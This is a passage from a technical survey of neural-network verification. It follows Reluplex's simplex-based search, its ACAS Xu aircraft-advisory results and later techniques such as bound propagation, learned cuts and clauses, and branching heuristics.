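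The example in the paper uses the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and asks for an x in [0, 1] with y in [0.5, 1]. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input, which is right for x ≥ 0.) Let p and P be the input and output of the first neuron, and q and Q those of the second. Three extra variables, whose limits are both 0, turn the network's equations into a tableau:

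a₁ = p − x

a₂ = q + x

a₃ = y − P − Q

All values start at 0, and the solver repairs limits before it repairs ReLU pairs.

| Step | x | p | P | q | Q | y | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Set y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with P, set a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | P differs from ReLU(p) |
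| 3. Set p to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, set a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with q, set a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The solver returns sat with x = 0.5, and it never had to decide whether a neuron is active.

This depended on a lucky choice in step 2, where the solver could instead have pivoted a₃ with Q. Then Q would become 0.5, and repairing the second pair would set q to 0.5. Since q = −x, x would have to be −0.5, which is outside the allowed region. Simplex would set q back to 0 and break the pair again, and a solver that always repaired it the same way would never finish.

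Reluplex therefore counts the repairs and pivots made for each pair and splits on that neuron when the count reaches 5. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment. It limits splitting to neurons that repeatedly need repair. It also guarantees that the search ends, because each pair can be repaired only a few times before it is split, and simplex terminates with a suitable rule for choosing pivots.

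The split rule in the 2017 paper only requires a neuron's input to be at least 0 in one branch and at most 0 in the other, which doesn't force the output to equal the ReLU of the input. But the proof that Reluplex can always reach an answer depends on any solution within the bounds also satisfying the ReLUs after all the splits. The extended journal version of 2021 fixes this by adding the equation "output equals input" to the active branch and setting the output to 0 in the inactive branch.

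### Avoiding splits and saving time

Reluplex also uses the tableau to tighten limits. For a row such as P = y − Q − a₃, the lower limit of P is at least the lower limit of y minus the upper limits of Q and a₃. Suppose the solver has already determined that the second neuron is inactive, so that Q = 0. Since y ≥ 0.5 and a₃ = 0, we get P ≥ 0.5, so the first neuron must be active. Here the property's condition on the output determines the phase of a hidden neuron. The layer-by-layer interval arithmetic of the first section cannot do this, because it only passes information from inputs to outputs.

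In the example, tightening the bounds would make it unnecessary to repair the ReLU pairs. Since x is in [0, 1], p is at least 0 and q is at most 0, so the phases of both ReLUs are known before the search starts. Simplex programs usually tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. Reluplex tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and those of the whole tableau every few thousand pivots, because each ReLU it eliminates this way may save a split.

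If a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the current branch is contradictory. The solver traces which splits caused the contradiction, a standard technique in SAT and SMT solvers called conflict analysis. For example, it may be eight splits deep when it finds a contradiction that already follows from the first five. It can then undo splits 8, 7 and 6 together. Without conflict analysis, it might have to find the same contradiction separately in each of the eight combinations of phases for those three splits.

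Reluplex saves time in a third way by using floating-point arithmetic. SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, which is at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. Floating-point arithmetic introduces rounding errors, so after every 5,000 pivots Reluplex inserts its current values into the original equations and measures the total error. If the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilds the current tableau from the original one, using far fewer pivots than it took to reach it the first time. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

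Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for neurons that are almost stable. If a neuron's input can fall only slightly below 0, the solver can exclude that small range and treat the neuron as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original problem, but if it finds none, the excluded range may still contain one.

### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

The first experiment compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer for linear programs and for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Katz and colleagues used two of the aircraft networks and eight simple queries, each a test of whether one output can reach a given constant. All eight are satisfiable. The time limit was four hours, and a dash means the solver found no answer.

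| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 s | 37 s | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 s | 9,780 s | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 s | 2 s | 7 s | 7 s | 93 s | 4 s | 7 s | 9 s |

Gurobi solved three queries and was faster than Reluplex on them. According to its logs, it finished quickly on queries that needed no case split and ran out of time on the rest. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor performance to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs, which they had to write as "if x ≥ 0 then x, else 0".

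The result for Gurobi depends partly on how the ReLUs were encoded. Each neuron had two yes/no variables for its phases, and a very large constant M switched off the constraints of the phase that did not apply. Gurobi starts with a relaxation in which yes/no variables can take fractional values. If both are 1/2, every constraint containing M becomes so loose that the neuron's output can be almost any non-negative number, whatever its input. This relaxation is nearly useless unless Gurobi derives better limits itself. Calculating limits for each neuron can help a lot, as the later verifier of Tjeng and colleagues showed on the same kind of optimizer. Reluplex beat this encoding, but a better one might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also included no unsatisfiable queries.

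### Results for the ten properties

The second experiment covers 171 pairs of a network and a property. Properties 1 to 4 apply to 36 to 45 networks each, and each of the others applies to one. In the table, splits are totals over all networks in the row, and depth is the largest number of nested splits per network, averaged over those networks.

| Property | Requirement | Result | Total time | Mean per network | Splits | Depth |
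|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 41 unsat, 4 timeouts | 394,517 s | 2.7 h | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| 2 | Same region: "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score | 35 sat | 82,419 s | 39 min | 284,515 | 44 |
| 2 | As above | 1 unsat | 463 s | 8 min | 88,388 | 55 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead, approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 unsat | 28,156 s | 11 min | 52,080 | 22 |
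| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 unsat | 12,475 s | 5 min | 23,940 | 21 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 unsat | 19,355 s | 5.4 h | 58,914 | 46 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 unsat | 180,288 s | 50 h | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – | – | – |
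| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 sat | 40,102 s | 11 h | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 unsat | 99,634 s | 28 h | 227,002 | 48 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 unsat | 19,944 s | 5.5 h | 88,520 | 49 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 instances in about ten days of computing, proving 130 and finding violations in 36. Nearly all the violations were of property 2, and the researchers later judged them acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advice. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

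All 45 networks have the same architecture, and the property 1 queries use the same input region and output condition, so the queries differ only in the networks' weights. Even so, 41 queries finished, in 2.7 hours on average, and four did not.

The size of the region explains some of the differences between properties. Property 7 allows any distance up to 60,760 feet and any angles and speeds in the networks' range, and the solver timed out on it. Properties 3 and 4 restrict all five inputs and were the quickest to prove on average, apart from the single proof for property 2. But if the upper speed limits of property 7 also apply to property 3, then property 5 has less than a quarter of property 3's volume, and it still took 29 times as long as the average network did for property 3. Property 9 has about 1.2 times property 3's volume and took 149 times as long. Properties 5 and 9 both require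 a particular piece of advice to have the lowest score, so the solver has to rule out four alternatives instead of one, but that would hardly account for the whole difference.

The number of splits does not determine the time either. The unsat results for properties 2 and 10 each took about 88,000 splits, but the first took 8 minutes (191 splits per second) and the second took 5.5 hours (about 4 per second). Reluplex made between 2 and 4 splits per second in all the other rows, so the run for property 2 is an outlier, which the paper does not explain.

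### One network, five points, five radii

In a third experiment, Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one network's advice at five arbitrary inputs and five perturbation radii δ. Times are in seconds.

| Point | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsat, 57 | unsat, 609 | sat, 24 | sat, 239 | sat, 135 |
| 2 | unsat, 5 | unsat, 57 | unsat, 285 | unsat, 1,167 | unsat, 5,880 |
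| 3 | unsat, 1 | unsat, 53 | unsat, 99 | unsat, 436 | unsat, 863 |
| 4 | unsat, 7 | unsat, 656 | sat, 1,168 | sat, 977 | sat, 2 |
| 5 | unsat, 6 | unsat, 221 | unsat, 1,331 | unsat, 4,344 | unsat, 14,560 |

As long as the answer stayed unsat, a larger radius always took longer. For point 5, the time rose from 6 seconds to four hours. Doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplied the volume of the box by 32, and the time by 9 for point 3, 11 for point 5 and 21 for point 2. The growth was fairly regular within each row, but the times differed a lot between rows. At radius 0.1, point 5 took 17 times as long as point 3, although the network and the answer were the same.

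Satisfiable queries show no such pattern. For point 4, Reluplex took 1,168 seconds to find a violation at radius 0.05 and 2 seconds at radius 0.1. The violation at 0.05 also lies in the two larger boxes, so it is a valid answer to all three queries, but the solver starts each one from scratch. For point 1, Reluplex was fastest on the smallest of the three boxes that contain a violation.

At radius 0.025, the proofs for points 1 and 4 took 609 and 656 seconds, compared with 53 to 221 for the other three points. Points 1 and 4 are robust at this radius but not at 0.05. A proof may take more work when a violation lies just outside the region, because the bounds then have less slack, but five points are only weak evidence for this. If it does, the time would be hard to predict, since the user doesn't know beforehand how close the nearest violation is.

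The time Reluplex takes at radius 0.025 does not reliably predict the time at 0.05. Doubling the radius multiplies the time by about 2 for point 3, 5 for point 2 and 6 for point 5. For point 1, the time falls to about 4% of its value at 0.025, because the answer changes to sat and Reluplex happens to find a violation quickly.

### Why the search stayed far below 2^300 branches

Reluplex examined far fewer branches than the roughly 10^90 combinations of phases. The largest completed search, for property 6, made 548,496 splits. A search tree has at most one more branch than it has splits, so this search examined at most about half a million branches.

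These results do not contradict the hardness proof, which sets no minimum time for particular networks. The 45 aircraft networks are all the same size, so the experiments do not show how the time grows with size. Reluplex also timed out five times on these networks, so even at this size it could not answer every query within the time limit.

Reluplex benefited because most neurons never needed a split of their own. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds eliminated all the others. The depths in the table are consistent with this, since 21 to 69 nested splits are 7% to 23% of the 300 neurons. These figures describe single branches, and the share of neurons split somewhere in the search may be higher because different branches can split on different neurons. Some of the remaining neurons were stable over the whole region, and others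 became stable only after certain splits. The paper does not count the two groups separately.

The small number of inputs is probably one reason. Each of the 300 neurons computes a function of the same five numbers, so their phases are closely connected. The 50 neurons of the first hidden layer have 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations of phases, but the 50 hyperplanes where they change phase cut five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. So at most one combination in 475 million can occur. A split in this layer also divides the input region, and the bounds of all later neurons become tighter on each smaller part.

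The networks built from 3-SAT formulas lack this advantage because they have many inputs, and a split on a forcing gadget fixes only one of them. The other gadgets may stay unstable for many more splits.

A query with few inputs can still be hard, however. Property 7 has the same five inputs as the rest, but its region covers their whole range. More neurons can therefore take either phase, and the solver has to split a much larger space before the bounds become useful.

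### The same networks in 2026

The annual competition for neural network verifiers still uses these networks. Ladner and colleagues list 186 instances for 2026, 15 more than the original 171, because the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Nine of the added instances are for property 2, and three each are for properties 3 and 4.

The original study left out these combinations. For properties 3 and 4, it omitted the networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. In that situation, "clear of conflict" may be sensible advice even if the intruder is straight ahead. The omitted combinations still work as benchmark queries, because each has a correct answer whether or not the property should hold.

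Each instance now has a limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues write that the original times ranged from seconds to days and that some instances never finished. They chose the new limit to fit the competition's maximum of six hours per benchmark (186 instances × 116 seconds is just under six hours), so it is a poor guide to how long the instances take. In 2017, Reluplex averaged more than 116 seconds per network on every property it settled. Ten of the 25 robustness queries would have finished within the limit.

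To prove property 6 within 116 seconds, a verifier has to be about 1,550 times as fast as Reluplex was in 2017. The 2017 paper does not name the machine, so it is unclear how much of such a gain would come from better algorithms and how much from better hardware. In the 2026 competition, 10 of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor, and the other three ran on one with 64 virtual processors. Even if they shared the work perfectly, 64 processors, each as fast as the one used in 2017, would need 47 minutes for property 6. That is still 24 times the 116-second limit, so the remaining speedup would have to come from faster processors or a better algorithm.

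If all the solvers ran on the same machine, the 2017 comparison better isolates the effect of software. Reluplex was 255 times as fast as MathSat on one of the two queries that MathSat solved, and 4,890 times as fast on the other. Part of this speedup came from replacing exact arithmetic with floating-point arithmetic, which gave up the guarantee of soundness. Comparing the number of splits would also remove the effect of hardware, but the results for properties 2 and 10 show that one split can take far longer than another.

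The 2026 competition also includes two variants called isomorphic_acasxu and monotonic_acasxu. Ladner and colleagues do not describe them and note that they were still waiting for some benchmark descriptions. The names suggest properties that compare two runs of a network or two networks with the same structure. Monotonicity usually means that a larger input leads to a larger output, so checking it involves two inputs. The older version of the VNN-LIB format could not express properties that apply a network more than once, but version 2.0, released in 2026, can.

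If the variants work this way, each query contains two copies of an aircraft network and therefore 600 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tried a similar construction in 2017 for what they call global robustness. They placed two copies of a network side by side, required their inputs to differ by at most δ, and asked whether the outputs could differ by more than ε. This property covers all inputs, while local robustness covers only a small box around one point. With twice as many ReLUs and no small region to restrict them, Reluplex could prove global robustness only for small networks.

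## Tighter bounds, learned clauses and better branching since Reluplex

A complete verifier's running time is roughly the number of subproblems in its search tree times the average time it spends on each. On property 6 of the aircraft networks, Reluplex made 548,496 splits at about three per second. Later verifiers shrink the tree by computing tighter bounds, recording why a branch failed and choosing more carefully which neuron to split. These methods add time to each subproblem, so they shorten the total run only if they remove enough subproblems. Other improvements reduce the time per subproblem without changing the tree, mainly by processing many subproblems together on a graphics processor (GPU).

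### The triangle relaxation

Let an unstable neuron have an input z between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and an output p = max(0, z). The graph of this function bends at z = 0, so linear constraints cannot express it exactly. The triangle relaxation replaces it with three inequalities:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ z, p ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The conditions p ≥ 0 and p ≥ z follow from the definition of the ReLU. The upper limit is the line through the end points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph never rises above it between those points because the ReLU is convex. The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no linear constraints on z and p alone can be tighter.

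The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1 this is 0.5, and for l = −0.1 and u = 1 it is 0.09. Tighter bounds on a neuron's input therefore tighten the relaxation even when they don't make the neuron stable.

In the example y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1. The upper limits are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x), so

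y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

Interval arithmetic gave y ≤ 2 and needed a split to rule out y ≥ 1.5. With the relaxation, the x terms cancel and no split is needed. The relaxation still isn't exact inside the interval, since at x = 0 it allows any y from 0 to 1, while the network outputs 0. This inexactness is also why the relaxation fails on the 3-SAT networks.

The same triangle appears when an optimizer such as Gurobi handles a ReLU with a variable a that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. Tjeng and colleagues' encoding includes p ≤ ua and p ≤ z − l(1 − a). If a may be fractional, the limit on p is highest at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where both constraints give the upper line of the triangle. The encoding Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi in effect used −M and M as l and u, which raises this line to (z + M)/2.

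### Bounds without a linear-programming solver

A linear program with one triangle per unstable neuron bounds the output of the whole network, but Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, note that this is too expensive for large networks. Most current verifiers use cheaper methods. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe the most common one, linear bound propagation, which works backwards from the output:

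1. Write the property as a quantity h that must be positive. In the example, h = 1.5 − y.
2. Replace each ReLU by a straight line, using a line below it where its coefficient is positive and a line above it where its coefficient is negative.
3. Repeat this layer by layer until only the inputs remain, which gives h ≥ Ax + c.
4. Take the minimum over the input box. If the box has radius ε around x₀, the minimum is Ax₀ + c − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

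In the example, both ReLUs have the coefficient −1, so the lower bound on h uses their upper lines. This gives h ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5, which proves the property. The computation consists of matrix products, which suit a GPU.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slope α for each neuron to improve the final bound. The β in its name refers to multipliers for the splits. Each split adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, which a method that only evaluates a formula over the whole box would ignore.

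The absolute-value network shows how a multiplier works. In the branch where the left neuron is active, x ≥ 0. The upper line for the right neuron is (1 − x)/2, which reaches 1 at the far end of the box, x = −1. But since x ≥ 0 in this branch, adding βx with any β ≥ 0 can only raise the limit, so (1 − x)/2 + βx is still valid there. With β = 1/2 the x cancels, and the limit is 1/2 over the whole box. (The true output is 0, and recomputing the neuron's own bounds would show this.)

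Every allowed choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time. The bound may be looser than the best possible one and cause extra splits, but each subproblem takes far less computation than solving a linear program. Shi and colleagues also process many subproblems in one batch and adapt the batch size to the GPU's memory.

### Cuts from refuted subproblems

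Branch and bound normally discards a subproblem once it has refuted it. Zhou and colleagues keep the result as a cutting plane, or cut, which is an extra linear inequality for the relaxation. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. Suppose the verifier has refuted a branch in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any violation must then have at least one of them active, so

a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

holds in every other subproblem too. In general, if a refuted branch made the neurons in a set P active and those in a set N inactive, the cut is

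Σ aᵢ (over P) − Σ aᵢ (over N) ≤ |P| − 1.

Such a cut may exclude real inputs of the network, but only inputs that satisfy the property.

A cut can tighten a bound before the verifier has split on any of its neurons, because the relaxation allows fractional values of a. In the absolute-value network, the branch with both neurons active contains only x = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. The cut is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. Each neuron's output is at most ua, and u = 1, so y ≤ a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. Without the cut, these two constraints alone would give y ≤ 2. (The full triangle already gives 1, so this network doesn't need the cut.)

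A cut from a branch with ten splits excludes only one in 1,024 combinations of those ten phases. BICCOS therefore scores the neurons on the path by their influence and tries to drop some from the cut. If the remaining phases are still enough to refute the subproblem, each dropped neuron doubles the share of combinations that the cut excludes. BICCOS also searches many shallow trees for cuts before the main search starts.

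An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a general optimizer, which may not return any before the time limit on large networks. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful cuts and solves more instances than earlier verifiers on many benchmarks, including large image classifiers. BICCOS uses one set of cuts for all subproblems, so it doesn't spend time adapting them to each subproblem's splits.

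### What tighter bounds saved in one experiment

Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, measured the effect of tighter bounds separately from other changes. They extended NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines clause learning with bound propagation, to create VeriStable. At selected points of the search, VeriStable picks up to 64 undecided neurons, preferring those with a bound close to 0, and uses an optimizer to tighten their bounds under the current splits. In the paper's small example, bound propagation places one neuron's input between −0.16 and 0.9. The optimizer raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is stable and needs no split.

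For the benchmark, they generated 608 combinations of digit classifiers and robustness properties and kept the 90 that two other verifiers, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, had not solved within 200 seconds. Removing the 39 that no verifier in the study solved within 900 seconds left 51, all unsat. The averages below include timeouts.

| Configuration | Solved (of 51) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
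| With tighter bounds | 6 | 833 s |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| With parallel search and tighter bounds | 38 | 431 s |
| With all three | 48 | 330 s |

Tighter bounds added 2 solved instances to the sequential version and 24 to the parallel one. Parallel search processes up to 4,000 subproblems together, which reduces the effective time per subproblem but doesn't shrink the tree, while the optimizer narrows the tree. Duong and colleagues found that the optimizer stabilized few neurons on average and mostly did so early in the search. Avoiding a split saves the most work at that stage, because it removes half of the tree below that point.

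The benchmark excludes every problem that two good verifiers solved quickly, so the gains apply to problems that need a large search. On an easy problem, running the optimizer would waste time.

### Learning a clause from a failed branch

Let v₁ be true if neuron 1 is active and false if it is inactive, and likewise for the other neurons. Suppose a verifier splits on neurons 2, 1 and 3 in that order and refutes the branch "2 active, 1 active, 3 inactive". It can record this as the clause

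¬v₂ ∨ ¬v₁ ∨ v₃.

This clause doesn't help in the rest of the same tree, because every other branch differs from the refuted one in at least one of the three phases and so already satisfies it. But if the contradiction came from neurons 1 and 3 alone, the clause shrinks to ¬v₁ ∨ v₃. If the verifier then moves to the half of the tree where neuron 2 is inactive and makes neuron 1 active, the shorter clause forces neuron 3 to be active, which saves a split without computing any bounds.

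Reluplex already traced which splits had caused a contradiction and used this to undo several at once. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a standard part of modern SAT solvers, also stores the result as a clause for later use, and the benefit depends on how short that clause is.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appeared in 2019, and version 2.0 followed in 2024. It still uses the simplex method, but it adds relaxations that tighten bounds and can split a query among parallel processes. It can also produce proofs of its unsat answers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a method for shortening these proofs and suggests deriving clauses from them, which no verifier known to its authors did at the time. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, built a verifier that derives clauses from proofs.

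Their example has three inputs i₁, i₂ and i₃ between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

v₁ = ReLU(i₁ − i₂), v₂ = ReLU(2i₂ + i₃), o = v₂ − v₁.

(Here v₁ and v₂ are the neurons' outputs.) The query asks for o ≤ −2. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts by which each neuron's output exceeds its input. They are never negative, and they are 0 when the neuron is active. Adding up the network's equations gives

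o = 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁ + a₂ − a₁.

When the first neuron is active, a₁ = 0, so o is at least −1 and the query fails. The proof uses a₁ = 0, a₂ ≥ 0 and the limits on the inputs. Only a₁ = 0 comes from a split, so the clause is "neuron 1 is not active". In a larger network, the same calculation would yield this one-neuron clause even if the solver had first split on ten unrelated neurons.

In longer proofs, some limits come from earlier deductions. PICID traces each one back until only the query and the splits remain, and drops deductions that the proof doesn't need. According to Isac and colleagues, earlier verifiers that searched for short clauses either had to call a linear-programming solver repeatedly or did not use a DPLL architecture. PICID instead starts from a proof that it has to produce anyway. It clearly outperformed an existing verifier and an existing SMT solver that produce proofs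 in the same format, but that comparison also includes the effect of a better SAT solver.

There is little evidence for the effect of clause learning alone, and the VeriStable table has no row with it turned off. The rows with restarts come closest to isolating its effect. When VeriStable restarts, it keeps only the learned clauses and splits in a different order. Restarts raised the number of solved instances from 14 to 17 without tighter bounds and from 38 to 48 with them, but the new order may account for part of this. They also slowed the easier instances, because the solver had to repeat some of its search.

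### Clauses that carry over to the next query

A clause that lists every split on its path rules out nothing more in the same search tree, but it may help in another one. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse such clauses across a sequence of related queries on one network. If the second query has a smaller input region and the same or a stricter output condition, every combination of phases that was impossible in the first query is still impossible. A larger input region may make some of those combinations possible.

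They added the method to Marabou. After computing bounds for a subproblem, the verifier passes the known phases to a SAT solver that holds the inherited clauses. The SAT solver either finds a contradiction or derives further phases.

In one test, the verifier searched for the largest safe perturbation radius for each of 1,000 digit images by trying one radius after another. Clauses learned at a larger radius remain valid at a smaller one, so the verifier could reuse them. Reuse cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185. The verifier recorded an average of 107.4 clauses per image, and these led to only 8.2 contradictions or derived phases, but even a few can save enough work if they occur high in the search tree.

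In another test, Marabou checked a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. It gave each query five seconds and, after a timeout, split the input box in half along its widest side and tried both halves with a longer time limit. It reused the clauses learned in the failed attempt on both halves. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and all 491 queries finished, compared with 489 before.

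The third test was to find the smallest set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable clauses. On these, the average size of the set hardly changed (848.5 pixels without reused clauses, 844.2 with them), and for about the first 20 seconds the version without clauses was sometimes slightly ahead because it did not have to record them. Elsaleh and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on how closely the queries follow from one another. There is no such gain when a verifier solves a benchmark instance on its own.

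### Scoring a neuron before splitting it

Branching heuristics score every unstable neuron and split on the one with the best score. Most scores estimate how much a split would improve the output bound. A simplified score multiplies the triangle's largest error, −lu/(u − l), by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound. A neuron with an input in [−1, 1] and a coefficient of −0.2 scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A neuron with an input in [−0.1, 1] and a coefficient of −2 scores 0.09 × 2 = 0.18, so it is split first even though it is nearly stable.

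Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, compare several heuristics:

- **BaBSR** estimates the improvement from bounds the verifier already has, so it is cheap.
- **Pseudo-impact**, which is specific to Marabou, estimates how much a split would reduce the total violation of the ReLU equations in the solver's trial assignment.
- **Filtered smart branching (FSB)**, the standard heuristic in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR to make a shortlist, then tries each split on the list and computes the new bounds.
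- **Lookahead** also starts from a shortlist but simulates further splits below each candidate. In the main experiments it simulates two levels.

One branching heuristic for Marabou simulates a split and counts how many neurons become stable in each branch. If the counts are a and b, the split's score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilizes 5 neurons in each branch scores 2.3, while one that stabilizes 9 in one branch and 1 in the other scores 0.8.

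A simple calculation supports preferring balanced splits. Suppose 100 neurons are unstable and every split settles 5 of them in each branch, counting the split neuron. The tree has 2^20 leaves, or about a million. If every split instead settles 9 neurons in one branch and 1 in the other, the number of leaves follows L(n) = L(n − 9) + L(n − 1) and reaches about 480 million.

Simulated splits can also produce new facts. If a neuron is active in both branches of another neuron's split, it must be active, so the verifier never has to split on it. Davis and colleagues use this inference in Marabou. It isn't sound in α,β-CROWN, because the way that verifier chooses its lines can loosen some bounds after others tighten.

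### Lookahead in Marabou and α,β-CROWN

The Marabou experiments used lookahead for the top five levels of the tree and the ordinary heuristic below them, with a 30-minute limit per instance. The NAP benchmark describes input regions by which neurons are active, NN4Sys contains networks for computer systems, and the MNIST networks classify handwritten digits. The table shows how many instances Marabou solved.

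| Benchmark | Instances | BaBSR | BaBSR + lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact + lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Adding lookahead to BaBSR increased the number of solved NAP instances by 57% but reduced the number solved on one MNIST set from 370 to 369. The choice of basic heuristic often mattered more than adding lookahead. Pseudo-impact solved 35 more instances than BaBSR on MNIST 2×256 and 53 fewer on MNIST 20×20, so neither heuristic is better in general.

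The NAP gain also depends strongly on the settings. Marabou solved 47 instances with the depth parameter at 5, as in the main experiment, but only 36 at each of 1, 4, 6 and 8, and 45 at 10. A smooth effect of better branching is unlikely to produce this pattern, so a gain of 6 instances is a safer estimate than 17. The instances solved in the main run took 3.7 seconds on average, with a limit of 1,800 seconds, so most of them must be quick to solve once the first few splits are right.

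Two instances show the trade-off between time spent on lookahead and the number of subproblems. On an easy NAP instance, lookahead took 2.17 seconds and raised the total time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard NN4Sys instance, it took 7.01 seconds and cut the total time from 537.62 to 66.14 seconds. To choose whether to use lookahead, the user would need to know beforehand which kind of instance it is, but this only becomes clear during the search.

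The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller, since FSB already looks one split ahead. This verifier first tries to find a violation with an attack algorithm, then computes bounds without splitting, and starts branch and bound only if both fail. On 1,072 image-classification instances from six sets, it solved 617 with FSB and 619 with lookahead. Of the 617, 411 were unsat instances that needed branch and bound. On such instances, lookahead saved 15% to 24% of the time on average, depending on the network.

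For activations other than the ReLU, a verifier must also choose where to split. A ReLU is linear on both sides of 0, but a sine curve has no such point. Shi and colleagues calculate good split points in advance by minimizing the total gap between the lines that bound the activation from above and below, and store them in a table. On one network with sine activations, their verifier proved 60% of the instances instead of 4%. The relaxation never becomes exact, unlike for ReLUs, because each piece of the curve is still bent after any number of splits.

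### The order of subproblems

A verifier also has to decide which open subproblem to work on next. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, start with the one most likely to contain a violation. Their score combines the depth d of the subproblem with its lower bound p̂, which is negative if the property is still open:

λ · d/K + (1 − λ) · p̂/p̂_min.

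K is the number of ReLUs, p̂_min is the most negative bound, and λ sets the relative weight of the score's two parts. Deep subproblems score higher because their relaxation is more accurate, so a negative bound there is less likely to be a false alarm. The method also explores some less promising branches to avoid relying too much on the score.

Fukuda and colleagues report speedups of up to 24.7 times, and Zhang and colleagues, who use a similar score with some randomness, report up to 80 times. Both maxima come from favourable cases. Ordering branches by such a score helps mainly with sat instances, where the search can stop at the first violation. For an unsat instance the verifier must refute every branch, so changing the order saves no time unless the verifier also learns clauses or cuts. Luck in the branch order also helps explain why Reluplex's times on satisfiable robustness queries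 were so irregular.

### How much of this is still SMT

All these verifiers decide the same kind of formula, so they all solve SMT problems in a broad sense. Strictly, SMT solving means the DPLL(T) design, in which a SAT solver and a separate theory solver exchange clauses.

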